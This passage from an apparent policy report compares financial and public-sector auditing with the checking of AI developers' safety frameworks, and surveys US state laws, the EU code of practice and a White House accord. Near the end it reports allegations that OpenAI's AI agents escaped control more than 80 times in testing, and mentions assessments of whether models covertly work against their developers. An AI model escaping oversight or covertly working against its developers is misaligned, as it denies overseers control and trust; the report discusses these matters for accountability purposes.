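| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside global networks, inspected annually | 52% | 18% |
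| US firms outside global networks, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside global networks | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so these figures don't give the failure rate for all audits. They do show that auditors sometimes sign off without good evidence, even in a profession with detailed standards and regular inspections. Audits of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

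It is unclear how much audits really improved. EY's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. However, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the regulator, the PCAOB, may have become more lenient. The US government had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget, and the four firms' final reports had dates spanning nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The author put the odds that the Big Four improved by chance at 1 in 14,000, but acknowledged that any explanation was speculative because the inspection process is confidential.

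The improvement may also be temporary. The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the PCAOB's chair plans to have inspectors look less at individual audit files and more at firms' systems of quality control. This change may make future rates hard to compare with these, and it would make the inspections themselves more procedural.

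Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise AI auditors. The dispute over the 2025 results suggests that such a body would need protection from political pressure and should publish enough for outsiders to judge whether improved inspection results reflect better audits or more lenient inspections.

### The expectation gap

An auditor who gives a clean opinion provides high but not absolute assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, based mainly on testing samples. Many people assume that a clean opinion means that the company is healthy, that there is no fraud, or that somebody has checked every transaction. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, people tend to ask why the auditor didn't see it coming. Accountants have used the term "expectation gap" since the 1970s for the difference between what people expect from an audit and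 what it provides.

In 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided the audit expectation gap into unreasonable public expectations and reasonable ones that auditors fail to meet. She then divided the failures into poor work and standards that require too little. Her analysis is more useful than treating the gap as only a matter of educating the public, as auditors sometimes do.

All of these problems appear in the two scandals. After Wirecard collapsed, EY argued that even very thorough procedures may not uncover a fraud in which several parties collude. That is true, but it is reasonable to expect an auditor to ask a bank whether it holds a client's cash. Enron also exposed a weak standard, the 3% rule, which allowed a company to keep a partnership off its books while outsiders carried very little of the risk. Investors would have been poorly informed even if auditors had checked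 compliance with that rule perfectly.

An AI developer that announces a successful outside "audit" could create the same misunderstanding if the assessor had only checked procedure.

### What carries over to AI

Accounts have an agreed unit and detailed rules for measuring each item. If two auditors disagree about Larkfield's cash, they can both check the bank's letter. Model risk has no agreed unit, so an assessor can't add Larkfield's biology result of 10% to a cybersecurity score. No accepted method converts that result into the probability that somebody will use the model to make a weapon. It would therefore be misleading to set a target of 5% and calculate from it how much testing an AI assessment needs.

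The audit risk model is still useful without the numbers. An assessor who has little evidence that a developer's controls work should do more substantive testing and ask whether different checks could fail for the same reason. If Larkfield's officer approved the release based on the biology evaluation, that approval adds almost no protection against a flaw in the evaluation.

A cloud company could confirm how much computing power Larkfield rented, and a contractor could confirm whether a filter had blocked its requests. The bigger difficulty is that nobody outside Larkfield holds a record of what its model can do. The assessor's best substitute is to test the model directly, which is more like counting stock in a warehouse than writing to a bank. But unlike a stock count, the testing can never be complete, because an untried prompt might still reveal a dangerous ability.

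Auditors cannot directly confirm some items in company accounts, such as how many of a bank's loans will go unpaid next year, so they examine the data, assumptions and method behind the estimate. This seems hard to do well. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report that inspectors found serious deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, the two largest firms after the Big Four. The most common deficiencies at both firms involved testing estimates and testing the data or reports used in substantive work. Assessors of AI evaluations have to do both kinds of testing without established measurement rules.

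Financial audits also cover a period that has ended, whereas AI models and the software around them keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that assessors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. The ISA 330 rule about retesting controls every third audit would work poorly for Larkfield, which releases eight models a year. It could release sixteen models in two years without a fresh test, unless the assessor treated each new model as a change that required one.

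Other practices of financial auditors carry over more easily. After Wirecard, no assessor should accept a screenshot of a test result when the original is available. Larkfield's assessor can copy the logs from the system that ran the evaluation. These logs are weaker evidence than a bank's confirmation because Larkfield controls the system and could alter them, so the assessor should also rerun some tests.

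The rule in paragraph 18 is also worth adopting for AI assessments, even if accountants abandon it. The assessor would do at least one substantive test for each severe risk in a developer's framework, even if the developer's files were in good order. At Larkfield, the assessor could repeat part of the biology evaluation with better prompts and tools than the company's own testers used.

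## How public-sector auditors separate compliance from performance

A government department can keep accurate accounts and follow every spending rule while running a programme that helps nobody. Financial audits would not reveal this, so national audit offices also examine whether programmes work. These performance audits resemble assessments of AI developers more closely than company audits do, because the auditor often has to judge results that have no agreed unit of measurement.

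### Financial, compliance and performance audits

INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, describes three main types of audit in its standard ISSAI 100, *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019). Suppose a ministry spends £5 million on training unemployed people. In a financial audit, the auditor determines whether the accounts report the £5 million correctly. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the ministry followed the rules that govern it, such as the legal conditions for getting a place on a course. In a performance audit, the auditor examines whether the training helped people find work and whether the ministry could have achieved as much for less money.

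According to INTOSAI, a compliance audit can check against policies, established codes and agreed terms as well as laws. An assessor who checks whether a developer kept the promises in its own safety framework is therefore doing something close to a compliance audit.

The types of audit also differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the audited body measures itself and the auditor tests the result. All financial audits are attestation engagements, since managers prepare the accounts. In a direct reporting engagement, the auditor chooses the criteria and takes the measurements. Performance audits are normally direct reporting engagements, and compliance audits can be either. Reviewing a developer's risk report resembles attestation, and an assessor who does only that depends on the developer's choice of what to measure.

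### Questions, criteria and evidence

Under ISSAI 3000, INTOSAI's *Performance Audit Standard* (2019), the auditor starts with a question about economy, efficiency or effectiveness and usually breaks it into narrower ones. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains these terms in *GAGAS Performance Audits* (2021). A programme is economical if it keeps the cost of its inputs low without sacrificing quality, efficient if it gets the most value from its resources, and effective if it achieves the intended results. GAO also suggests considering whether officials act ethically and treat people equitably.

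Effectiveness is the hardest of these to establish. If 60 of every 100 trainees find jobs, the ministry may have met its target. But if 55 of every 100 similar people find jobs without training, the courses probably helped only about five. GAO warns that meeting its objectives does not prove a programme was effective unless auditors can also show that it caused or contributed to the outcome.

The auditor next needs criteria. A compliance auditor can often take them from a rule, but a performance auditor may have to develop them from research, good practice elsewhere or the programme's stated aims. INTOSAI requires the auditor to discuss the criteria with the audited body and to publish them with their sources. The auditor makes the final choice, so that the audited body doesn't set the standard it is judged by.

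The evidence must be relevant, valid and reliable. Evidence is valid if it represents what it is supposed to represent, so a count of training certificates, however accurate, would be a poor measure of skill. According to GAO's *Requirements*, the evidence section of the US audit standards, what auditors observe or calculate themselves is generally more reliable than what they learn indirectly. A large volume of evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. INTOSAI acknowledges that even good evidence in a performance audit tends to be persuasive rather than conclusive.

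US auditors build a finding from up to four elements: the criteria, the condition they found, the cause of any difference between the two, and the effect of that difference. If a finding includes only the first two, readers may learn that a programme failed but get no help in fixing it.

### Results, problems and systems

ISSAI 3000 requires a performance auditor to choose one of three approaches or combine them. The table applies them to Larkfield and its biology evaluation.

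| Approach | What the auditor examines | When it fits | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result-oriented | Whether the intended outcomes or outputs occurred | The objectives are clear | Does the biology evaluation detect models that could help an attacker? |
| Problem-oriented | The causes of a known problem | People agree that something has gone wrong | Why did a dangerous ability go unnoticed until after release? |
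| System-oriented | Whether management systems function properly | The desired results are unclear or disputed | Do test results reach the officer who approves releases? |

The choice affects how auditors use controls. In a system-oriented audit, a weak control can be the main finding. In an audit of results, according to Graduate School USA's *Planning in Performance Audits*, auditors examine controls to identify the cause of good or poor performance. They would first find out whether Larkfield's evaluation can detect a dangerous model, then look at approvals and staffing to explain why it can or can't.

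There is a reasonable case for using the system-oriented approach at AI developers, since nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable. But an assessor can still measure more immediate outcomes, such as whether a filter blocks the requests it was built to block, because people can agree on those without agreeing on how much risk to accept.

American auditors follow the Government Auditing Standards, known as the Yellow Book or GAGAS. The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. It mainly changed how audit organisations manage the quality of their work.

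GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements* groups performance audit objectives into four categories: effectiveness and results, internal control, compliance, and prospective analysis. Compliance can thus be one objective of a performance audit, while the international standards treat compliance auditing as a separate type that auditors may combine with the others. The American arrangement makes it easy to examine in one audit whether staff followed a rule and whether the rule achieved anything. It also means that auditors may call their work a performance audit without measuring results.

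In prospective analysis, auditors use stated assumptions to draw conclusions about what may happen, such as the likely effects of a proposed policy. AI assessors need something similar, because a safety framework mostly concerns harms that haven't happened.

### An audit of Canada's tax helplines

In 2025, Canada's national audit office examined whether the tax authority's call centres gave people timely and accurate information on personal taxes, benefits and business taxes (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, statement to a parliamentary committee, 2025). This question was about results, though the agency also had procedures to examine, including a new call system and a scheme for evaluating its agents.

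For timeliness, the agency had set its own benchmark of answering 65% of calls within 15 minutes. It managed 18% in 2024–25, according to Wealth Professional's *Tax filing preparation body slams CRA following scathing auditor general report*. To test accuracy, the auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025, asked general tax questions, and checked whether the agents answered correctly. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency’s contact centres are not providing taxpayers with timely and accurate information* reports that agents accurately answered just over 54% of questions about business tax or benefits, but only 17% of questions about individual tax.

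The auditors then looked at how the agency evaluated its agents and found that less than 9% of an agent's total score depended on the accuracy of the information given to callers. This low weighting is a plausible cause of the wrong answers, although agents might not have done better under a different scheme. An auditor who checked only that managers had completed the evaluations could have missed the problem.

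In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), the Canada Revenue Agency disputed how much the figures showed. It pointed out that the 17% accuracy rate for general enquiries came from 50 calls, that such enquiries make up roughly 20% of the calls it receives, and that they often call for judgment. These are fair limits on the finding, but accuracy still looks low. If the 50 calls were a random sample, the true rate for such questions would probably be between 9% and 30%.

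### Power's argument about auditing systems of control

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, including in hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors had drifted from examining the work itself to examining the organisation's own system for controlling quality, which he called the "control of control". They did so because inspecting lessons or operations is expensive and requires expertise that auditors often lack.

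An organisation that expects such an audit has a reason to create things the auditor can check, so it writes policies, appoints a quality manager and produces records of review. Power described two ways this can go wrong. The paperwork may become separate from the work, so that the organisation passes the audit and nothing else changes, or it may take over the work, so that staff concentrate on producing good records. In both cases, the audit may reassure outsiders without giving them much information about quality.

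A British home insulation programme had several layers of checking. Energy suppliers paid for the work and had to check that it was done by a business registered with TrustMark, a government-endorsed quality scheme. Installers needed a certificate from a body that another organisation had accredited. According to the National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025), officials estimated from audits of 758 projects that 98% of the homes with external wall insulation had major faults that needed repair. The quality system was introduced in 2021 but gave no warning of a widespread problem until October 2024.

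This seems to strongly support Power, but the same investigation contains evidence against a simple version of his argument. Two other government schemes also relied on TrustMark, and comparable audits found major faults in 12% of their external wall insulation. Layers of checking alone can't explain a difference that large. Property Reporter's *New audit exposes years of government neglect in energy efficiency scheme* lists other causes identified by the National Audit Office (NAO), including an under-skilled workforce, subcontracting to uncertified installers and commercial incentives to cut corners. Moreover, the warning in October 2024 came from TrustMark's analysis of its own audit data.

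Auditors also have good reasons to examine systems. They can't watch every operation or inspect every wall, and a working control protects the cases they don't sample. Power relied more on argument and illustration than on measurements of how often audits turn into ritual, and the Canadian auditors' telephone calls show that audits don't inevitably do so.

Things were not reliably better before these audits. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, trusting the professionals left parents with even less protection than a superficial audit might have given them. An inquiry that reported in 2001 estimated that 30 to 35 more babies had died after heart surgery there between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical unit. It found no agreed standards for judging the quality of care and confusion about who was responsible for monitoring it.

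### Targets in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005, the British government gave hospitals and ambulance services in England annual star ratings that depended heavily on a few targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the effects in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

Reported performance improved considerably. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004. But some organisations had met their targets in ways that did nothing for patients or harmed them. Hospitals left people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. About a third of ambulance services had altered their records so that slower responses appeared to meet an eight-minute target. One eye hospital had a target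 for new patients' waits and shortened them by cancelling or delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood argued that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was real, because the government had not set up systematic checks on the data. Some of it probably was real. Carol Propper and colleagues (2008), in *Did “Targets and Terror” Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the same regime, and found that the English policy had reduced long waits.

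Bevan and Hood recommended making the measurements less predictable and adding independent checks of the data and visits by people who could see what wasn't measured. Published rubric scores for AI developers can also become targets. An AI assessor could keep test tasks private and choose which results to rerun only after the developer has submitted them all.

### Mid Staffordshire

Patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, suffered severe neglect between 2005 and 2009. Robert Francis, a barrister who led two inquiries, heard that staff had left patients in soiled bedding and put food and water out of their reach. In the emergency department, receptionists with no medical training judged how urgently patients needed treatment.

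During this period the trust declared that it met the national core standards. In February 2008, the regulator Monitor made it a foundation trust, a status that gave well-run hospitals more independence. Monitor had concentrated on the trust's finances and governance. The following month, the Healthcare Commission, a separate regulator, began investigating the trust because of high death rates among emergency patients. The trust's managers had blamed the figures on errors in recording diagnoses.

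The commission's annual ratings had relied heavily on hospitals' own declarations and had not exposed the neglect. Its investigators learned much more by visiting the wards, reading patients' notes and interviewing patients, relatives and staff. They found that doctors had sometimes left seriously ill patients to treat people with minor complaints who were about to exceed the four-hour limit.

In his 2013 report, Francis criticised standards and checks that did not focus on how a service affected patients. Mid Staffordshire shows that several official checks can fail together when they all rely on the organisation's account of itself, though one extreme case can't show how often approvals accompany bad care. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to the death rates would be a surprising test result that the company attributes to a scoring error. The company may be right, but an assessor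 should see the raw outputs before accepting that explanation.

### Weaknesses of performance audit

Performance auditors can also reach poor conclusions, and an audited body can reject criteria that the auditor developed. Discussing the criteria with the body in advance makes rejection less likely, but lets the body argue for easier ones.

Auditors may also know too little about the subject. INTOSAI allows them to consult outside experts, who must be independent, but holds the auditors fully responsible for the conclusions. This works well if they can follow the expert's reasoning, but on a narrow question about virology they may have to take the answer on trust. In a small field, the best-qualified people may already work for the organisation under audit.

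Outcomes are harder to attribute to an AI developer's safety framework than to a training programme. GAO gives the example of comparing people who received housing vouchers with similar people who did not. Nobody can compare a hundred developers with safety frameworks to a hundred without them, and the disasters the frameworks are meant to prevent should be rare even without them. A year without an attack involving Larkfield's model is therefore poor evidence that its framework works. The assessor can still run smaller comparisons, such as giving the same harmful requests to the model with its safeguards on and off.

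Public auditors are also reluctant to judge policy. Under ISSAI 3000, a performance audit does not question the legislature's intentions and decisions, although it can show that shortcomings in a law have stopped a programme from working. This restraint makes sense when elected representatives have made the decision. It is much less appropriate for a threshold that a company has chosen for itself, such as Larkfield's 20%, because the company's executives have no comparable authority to decide how much danger other people should face. An assessor who declines to question that threshold because it is "policy" would be giving the company too much deference.

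### What an AI assessor can borrow

An assessor can start from results without any special legal status. Larkfield's assessor could ask whether the biology evaluation can detect a dangerous model, publish the criteria, and write up a finding in the American form. Suppose the assessor repeats the 20 attempts with better prompts and tools, and the model succeeds in six.

- **Criteria:** testers should make as much effort as a determined attacker would.
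- **Condition:** Larkfield's testers used plain prompts and recorded a success rate of 10%, while stronger elicitation produced 30%.
- **Cause:** the release schedule gave the testers three days for the evaluation.
- **Effect:** the model may have crossed the 20% threshold without the stronger safeguards that the framework requires.

This finding is more useful than a statement that Larkfield completed its evaluation, even though 20 attempts is a small sample. The company can also act on it by fixing the schedule.

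The Canadian auditors' test calls carry over well to AI safeguards. An assessor can open ordinary customer accounts and try to get past the safeguards without telling the developer which accounts to watch. This shows how the safeguards work with real users, but it can't cover models that only the developer's staff use, or show why a test was poor. For that the assessor needs internal access, which public auditors have a considerable advantage in getting.

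National audit offices have legal mandates to examine government bodies, and generally choose what to audit without the audited body's agreement. In Britain, the National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the National Audit Office a right to the documents needed to examine how departments spend money. The office reports to Parliament, whose committees can question officials in public. An assessor appointed by Larkfield has only the rights the company grants by contract. A good contract can secure access to records and the right to publish, but Larkfield can refuse to sign it, or decline to renew it after a critical report.

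Even public auditors have weaker powers over private companies. In the insulation case, the National Audit Office relied mainly on information from the government department and the energy regulator, both of which it audits. TrustMark and the national accreditation body are private companies that it does not audit, so it worked with their support. It did not inspect homes or gather evidence directly from installers. If legislators gave a national audit office the job of assessing AI developers, they would therefore also have to give it the right to enter the companies, see their records and test their models.

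## What laws and voluntary pledges ask assessors to check

Legislators have so far given AI assessors few of the powers that national audit offices have. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the safety frameworks of the largest developers, but only Illinois requires an outside audit, mainly to check compliance. The European Union's code of practice comes much closer to a substantive assessment, because it calls for outsiders to evaluate the models themselves.

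### California's duty to follow a published framework

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they deal with catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

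The framework has to cover subjects such as thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance and "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". But the developer only has to describe its approach to third-party assessment, much as the Seoul commitments asked companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators took part, but no outsider has to check the framework or the report.

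Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 therefore turned a voluntary policy into a legal obligation, although the company still writes the policy. An assessor hired to check whether a developer is meeting that obligation would be doing a compliance audit.

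### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it uses the same basic template as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither New York nor California requires annual outside audits.

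A 2025 text of the New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to "state compliance requirements with sufficient detail and specificity" for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol. This would have made it harder for a developer to write a protocol that nobody could check, but it would not have required an assessor to judge the protocol's quality.

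### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The state House had passed it by 110 votes to none. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The act covers large frontier developers, and its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws.

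Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers must hire an independent third party "to audit their compliance annually". The law firm DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), less precisely calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, which could give readers the impression that auditors will test the models.

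An audit of compliance with this act can go somewhat further than checking whether a developer kept its promises, because the act specifies what a framework must address. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) includes catastrophic-risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the developer's internal use of its models among the required subjects. An auditor could therefore report that a framework left out one of these subjects. The auditor could also find that a developer missed the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. That deadline is 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

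The framework largely determines whether the auditor has to examine the quality of an evaluation. If Larkfield promised to test its models with as much effort as a determined attacker would make, an auditor would have to judge the elicitation to confirm compliance. But if it promised only "a biology evaluation", a dated test log might be enough.

Even a narrow audit would be better than taking developers at their word. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An auditor with access to system records might catch a gap like the one in Anthropic's filters.

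The act also has rules on access, how long to keep audit results and publishing them, though it exempts some information from public records requests. Each violation can cost a developer up to $3 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a page from the technology supplier Carahsoft. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill in Congress with a similar requirement. It would make large developers undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. As in the states, the developer would document these protocols itself.

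### California's two laws on auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on third-party AI assessors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains how they fit together. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors, and only those on it will be allowed to offer or conduct AI audits. The coalition is an advocacy group whose members testified at hearings on both measures, but its description of them is straightforward.

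As the coalition describes them, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The laws' effect on what auditors check will depend mostly on the working groups. The groups could write standards for inspecting approvals and logs, which would be quicker to agree on. They could also require auditors to examine elicitation and repeat some tests, but they would then have to decide what counts as adequate work while researchers still disagree about methods.

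Who must register depends on how the state defines an AI audit. A broad definition could require research groups that test models to register alongside accounting firms, while a narrow one could let a firm avoid registration by calling its work an "evaluation". Registration may help control conflicts of interest, but it doesn't show that an auditor understands virology or network security.

Virginia's legislature has taken an earlier step in the same direction by telling a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law.

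### The European code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they are meeting the AI Act, which applies to them whether or not they sign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

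Signatories to the code commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. The evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, and the elicitation should match what realistic attackers could do. The code therefore requires assessors to produce fresh evidence about the model, and checking that a signatory's logs and signatures are in order does not meet that requirement.

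There are two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. This avoids repeating expensive work for a minor update. The code sets conditions, including that the new model should not do meaningfully better on relevant benchmarks, but the developer makes the comparison. If Larkfield used plain prompts to test both its seventh and eighth models, both might score 10% even though the eighth was much more capable. Those scores could help exempt the eighth model from the outside evaluation that would have exposed the weak testing.

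The other exception covers a signatory that cannot find qualified evaluators despite starting its search early. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is understandable while few people can do this work, but a signatory may also fail to attract qualified evaluators because it offers low fees or restrictive terms.

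Signatories that use either exception must justify this in the model report they send to the EU's AI Office. The public may see much less, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The code carries no fines, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company under the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the code, signatories must also assess both the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it at least once a year. The Seoul commitments made the same distinction, but under the code the company can do both assessments itself.

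### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that no court can enforce. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the companies agreed to watch for risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators judge how well these controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response to them.

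Checking whether controls work could involve very different tasks. For a required sign-off, an assessor might check whether the right person signed in time. For a filter meant to block questions about biological weapons, the assessor would have to try to get past it. The accord lets companies choose their controls, so an assessor could find that every control works without knowing whether they are enough.

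Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same pledge through assessments of very different quality. The criticism is correct, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work.

OpenAI's first agreements under the accord, which it announced in November 2026, are mostly substantive. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four organisations will do:

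- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs on its models late in training.
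- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it finds.

OpenAI says it will give assessors source code, training data and unfinished versions of models where they need them. This is much better access than most outside assessors have had. But none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI followed its own Preparedness Framework, and Goodfire's work is closer to research help than to assessment. Another signatory could keep the pledge by hiring an accounting firm to review its approvals.

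### When the developer writes the criteria

The American state laws share a loophole. They require a company to keep promises it writes itself, so the company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Suppose Larkfield is choosing between two commitments for its framework. The first is to test every model with the tools a determined attacker would use, and to delay release if the model succeeds in 20% of attempts. The second is to "carry out appropriate testing and take proportionate measures". In California, each breach of the first could cost Larkfield up to $1 million, but it could hardly breach the second. The law would therefore expose Larkfield to greater penalties for making the more careful commitment, and an auditor might give it the same favourable report either way.

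A developer can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the company does not need the state's approval. Larkfield could raise its threshold from 20% to 40%, explain that the old threshold was too cautious, and still comply with a model that would have failed under the old one.

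Ambiguous wording also makes compliance harder to check. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI rejected a claim that it had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model. The two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment for any model with High cyber capability, or only for one that could also act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had written the disputed passage, so it was well placed to argue for the more lenient reading.

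The loophole has limits. SB 53 requires a framework to address certain subjects, so a single vague sentence about "appropriate testing" would probably not qualify as a framework. Anyone can read the published text and criticise it. Developers must also report serious incidents, whatever their frameworks contain.

The main argument for letting companies write the criteria is that regulators don't yet know enough to write better ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Governments can then check the companies' claims and use what they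 learn to write later rules. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended principles based on "trust but verify".

This is a good argument against writing today's test methods into a statute. Anthropic dropped its requirement to use 1% of compute on elicitation when it rewrote its policy in 2024, and a legislature would probably have taken longer to remove such a rule. Different frameworks also let regulators compare approaches.

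Vague frameworks produce poor evidence. If a company promises "appropriate" testing and something goes wrong, regulators learn little about which threshold or method failed. Singer and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they say one of the choices California has to make early is how detailed frameworks should be. They also expect the state to need stronger evaluation and assessment, and say SB 53 should not be the last word on governing advanced AI.

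One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the outcome, and the report discloses the moves.

The 2025 New York text suggests a sensible compromise, in which a law lets a developer choose its own thresholds and methods but requires it to state them precisely enough for an outsider to check. Someone would still have to judge whether a threshold was a good one, but they would have a specific figure to assess.

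### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

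The state brought its two claims against OpenAI under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not under the clause in SB 53 that penalises a developer for breaking its framework. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" to support its argument that the company misled the public when it described its testing as secure and closely monitored.

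The state may have chosen this law because it wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides for fines. The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That is far below the maximum fine under SB 53, but a court could count many violations.

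A company cannot avoid these legal claims as easily by writing a vague framework, because it can still mislead people by making stronger statements in a blog post. In the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. That is a question about substance, so records showing that OpenAI had followed every procedure would not settle it.

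In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

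Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on unfair competition law. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so outside groups that think a developer has broken its framework need another legal route.

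### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Date | What an outsider must check | Who may do it | Maximum penalty for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing, though the state can penalise breaches of a framework | Developer's choice | $1 million per violation |
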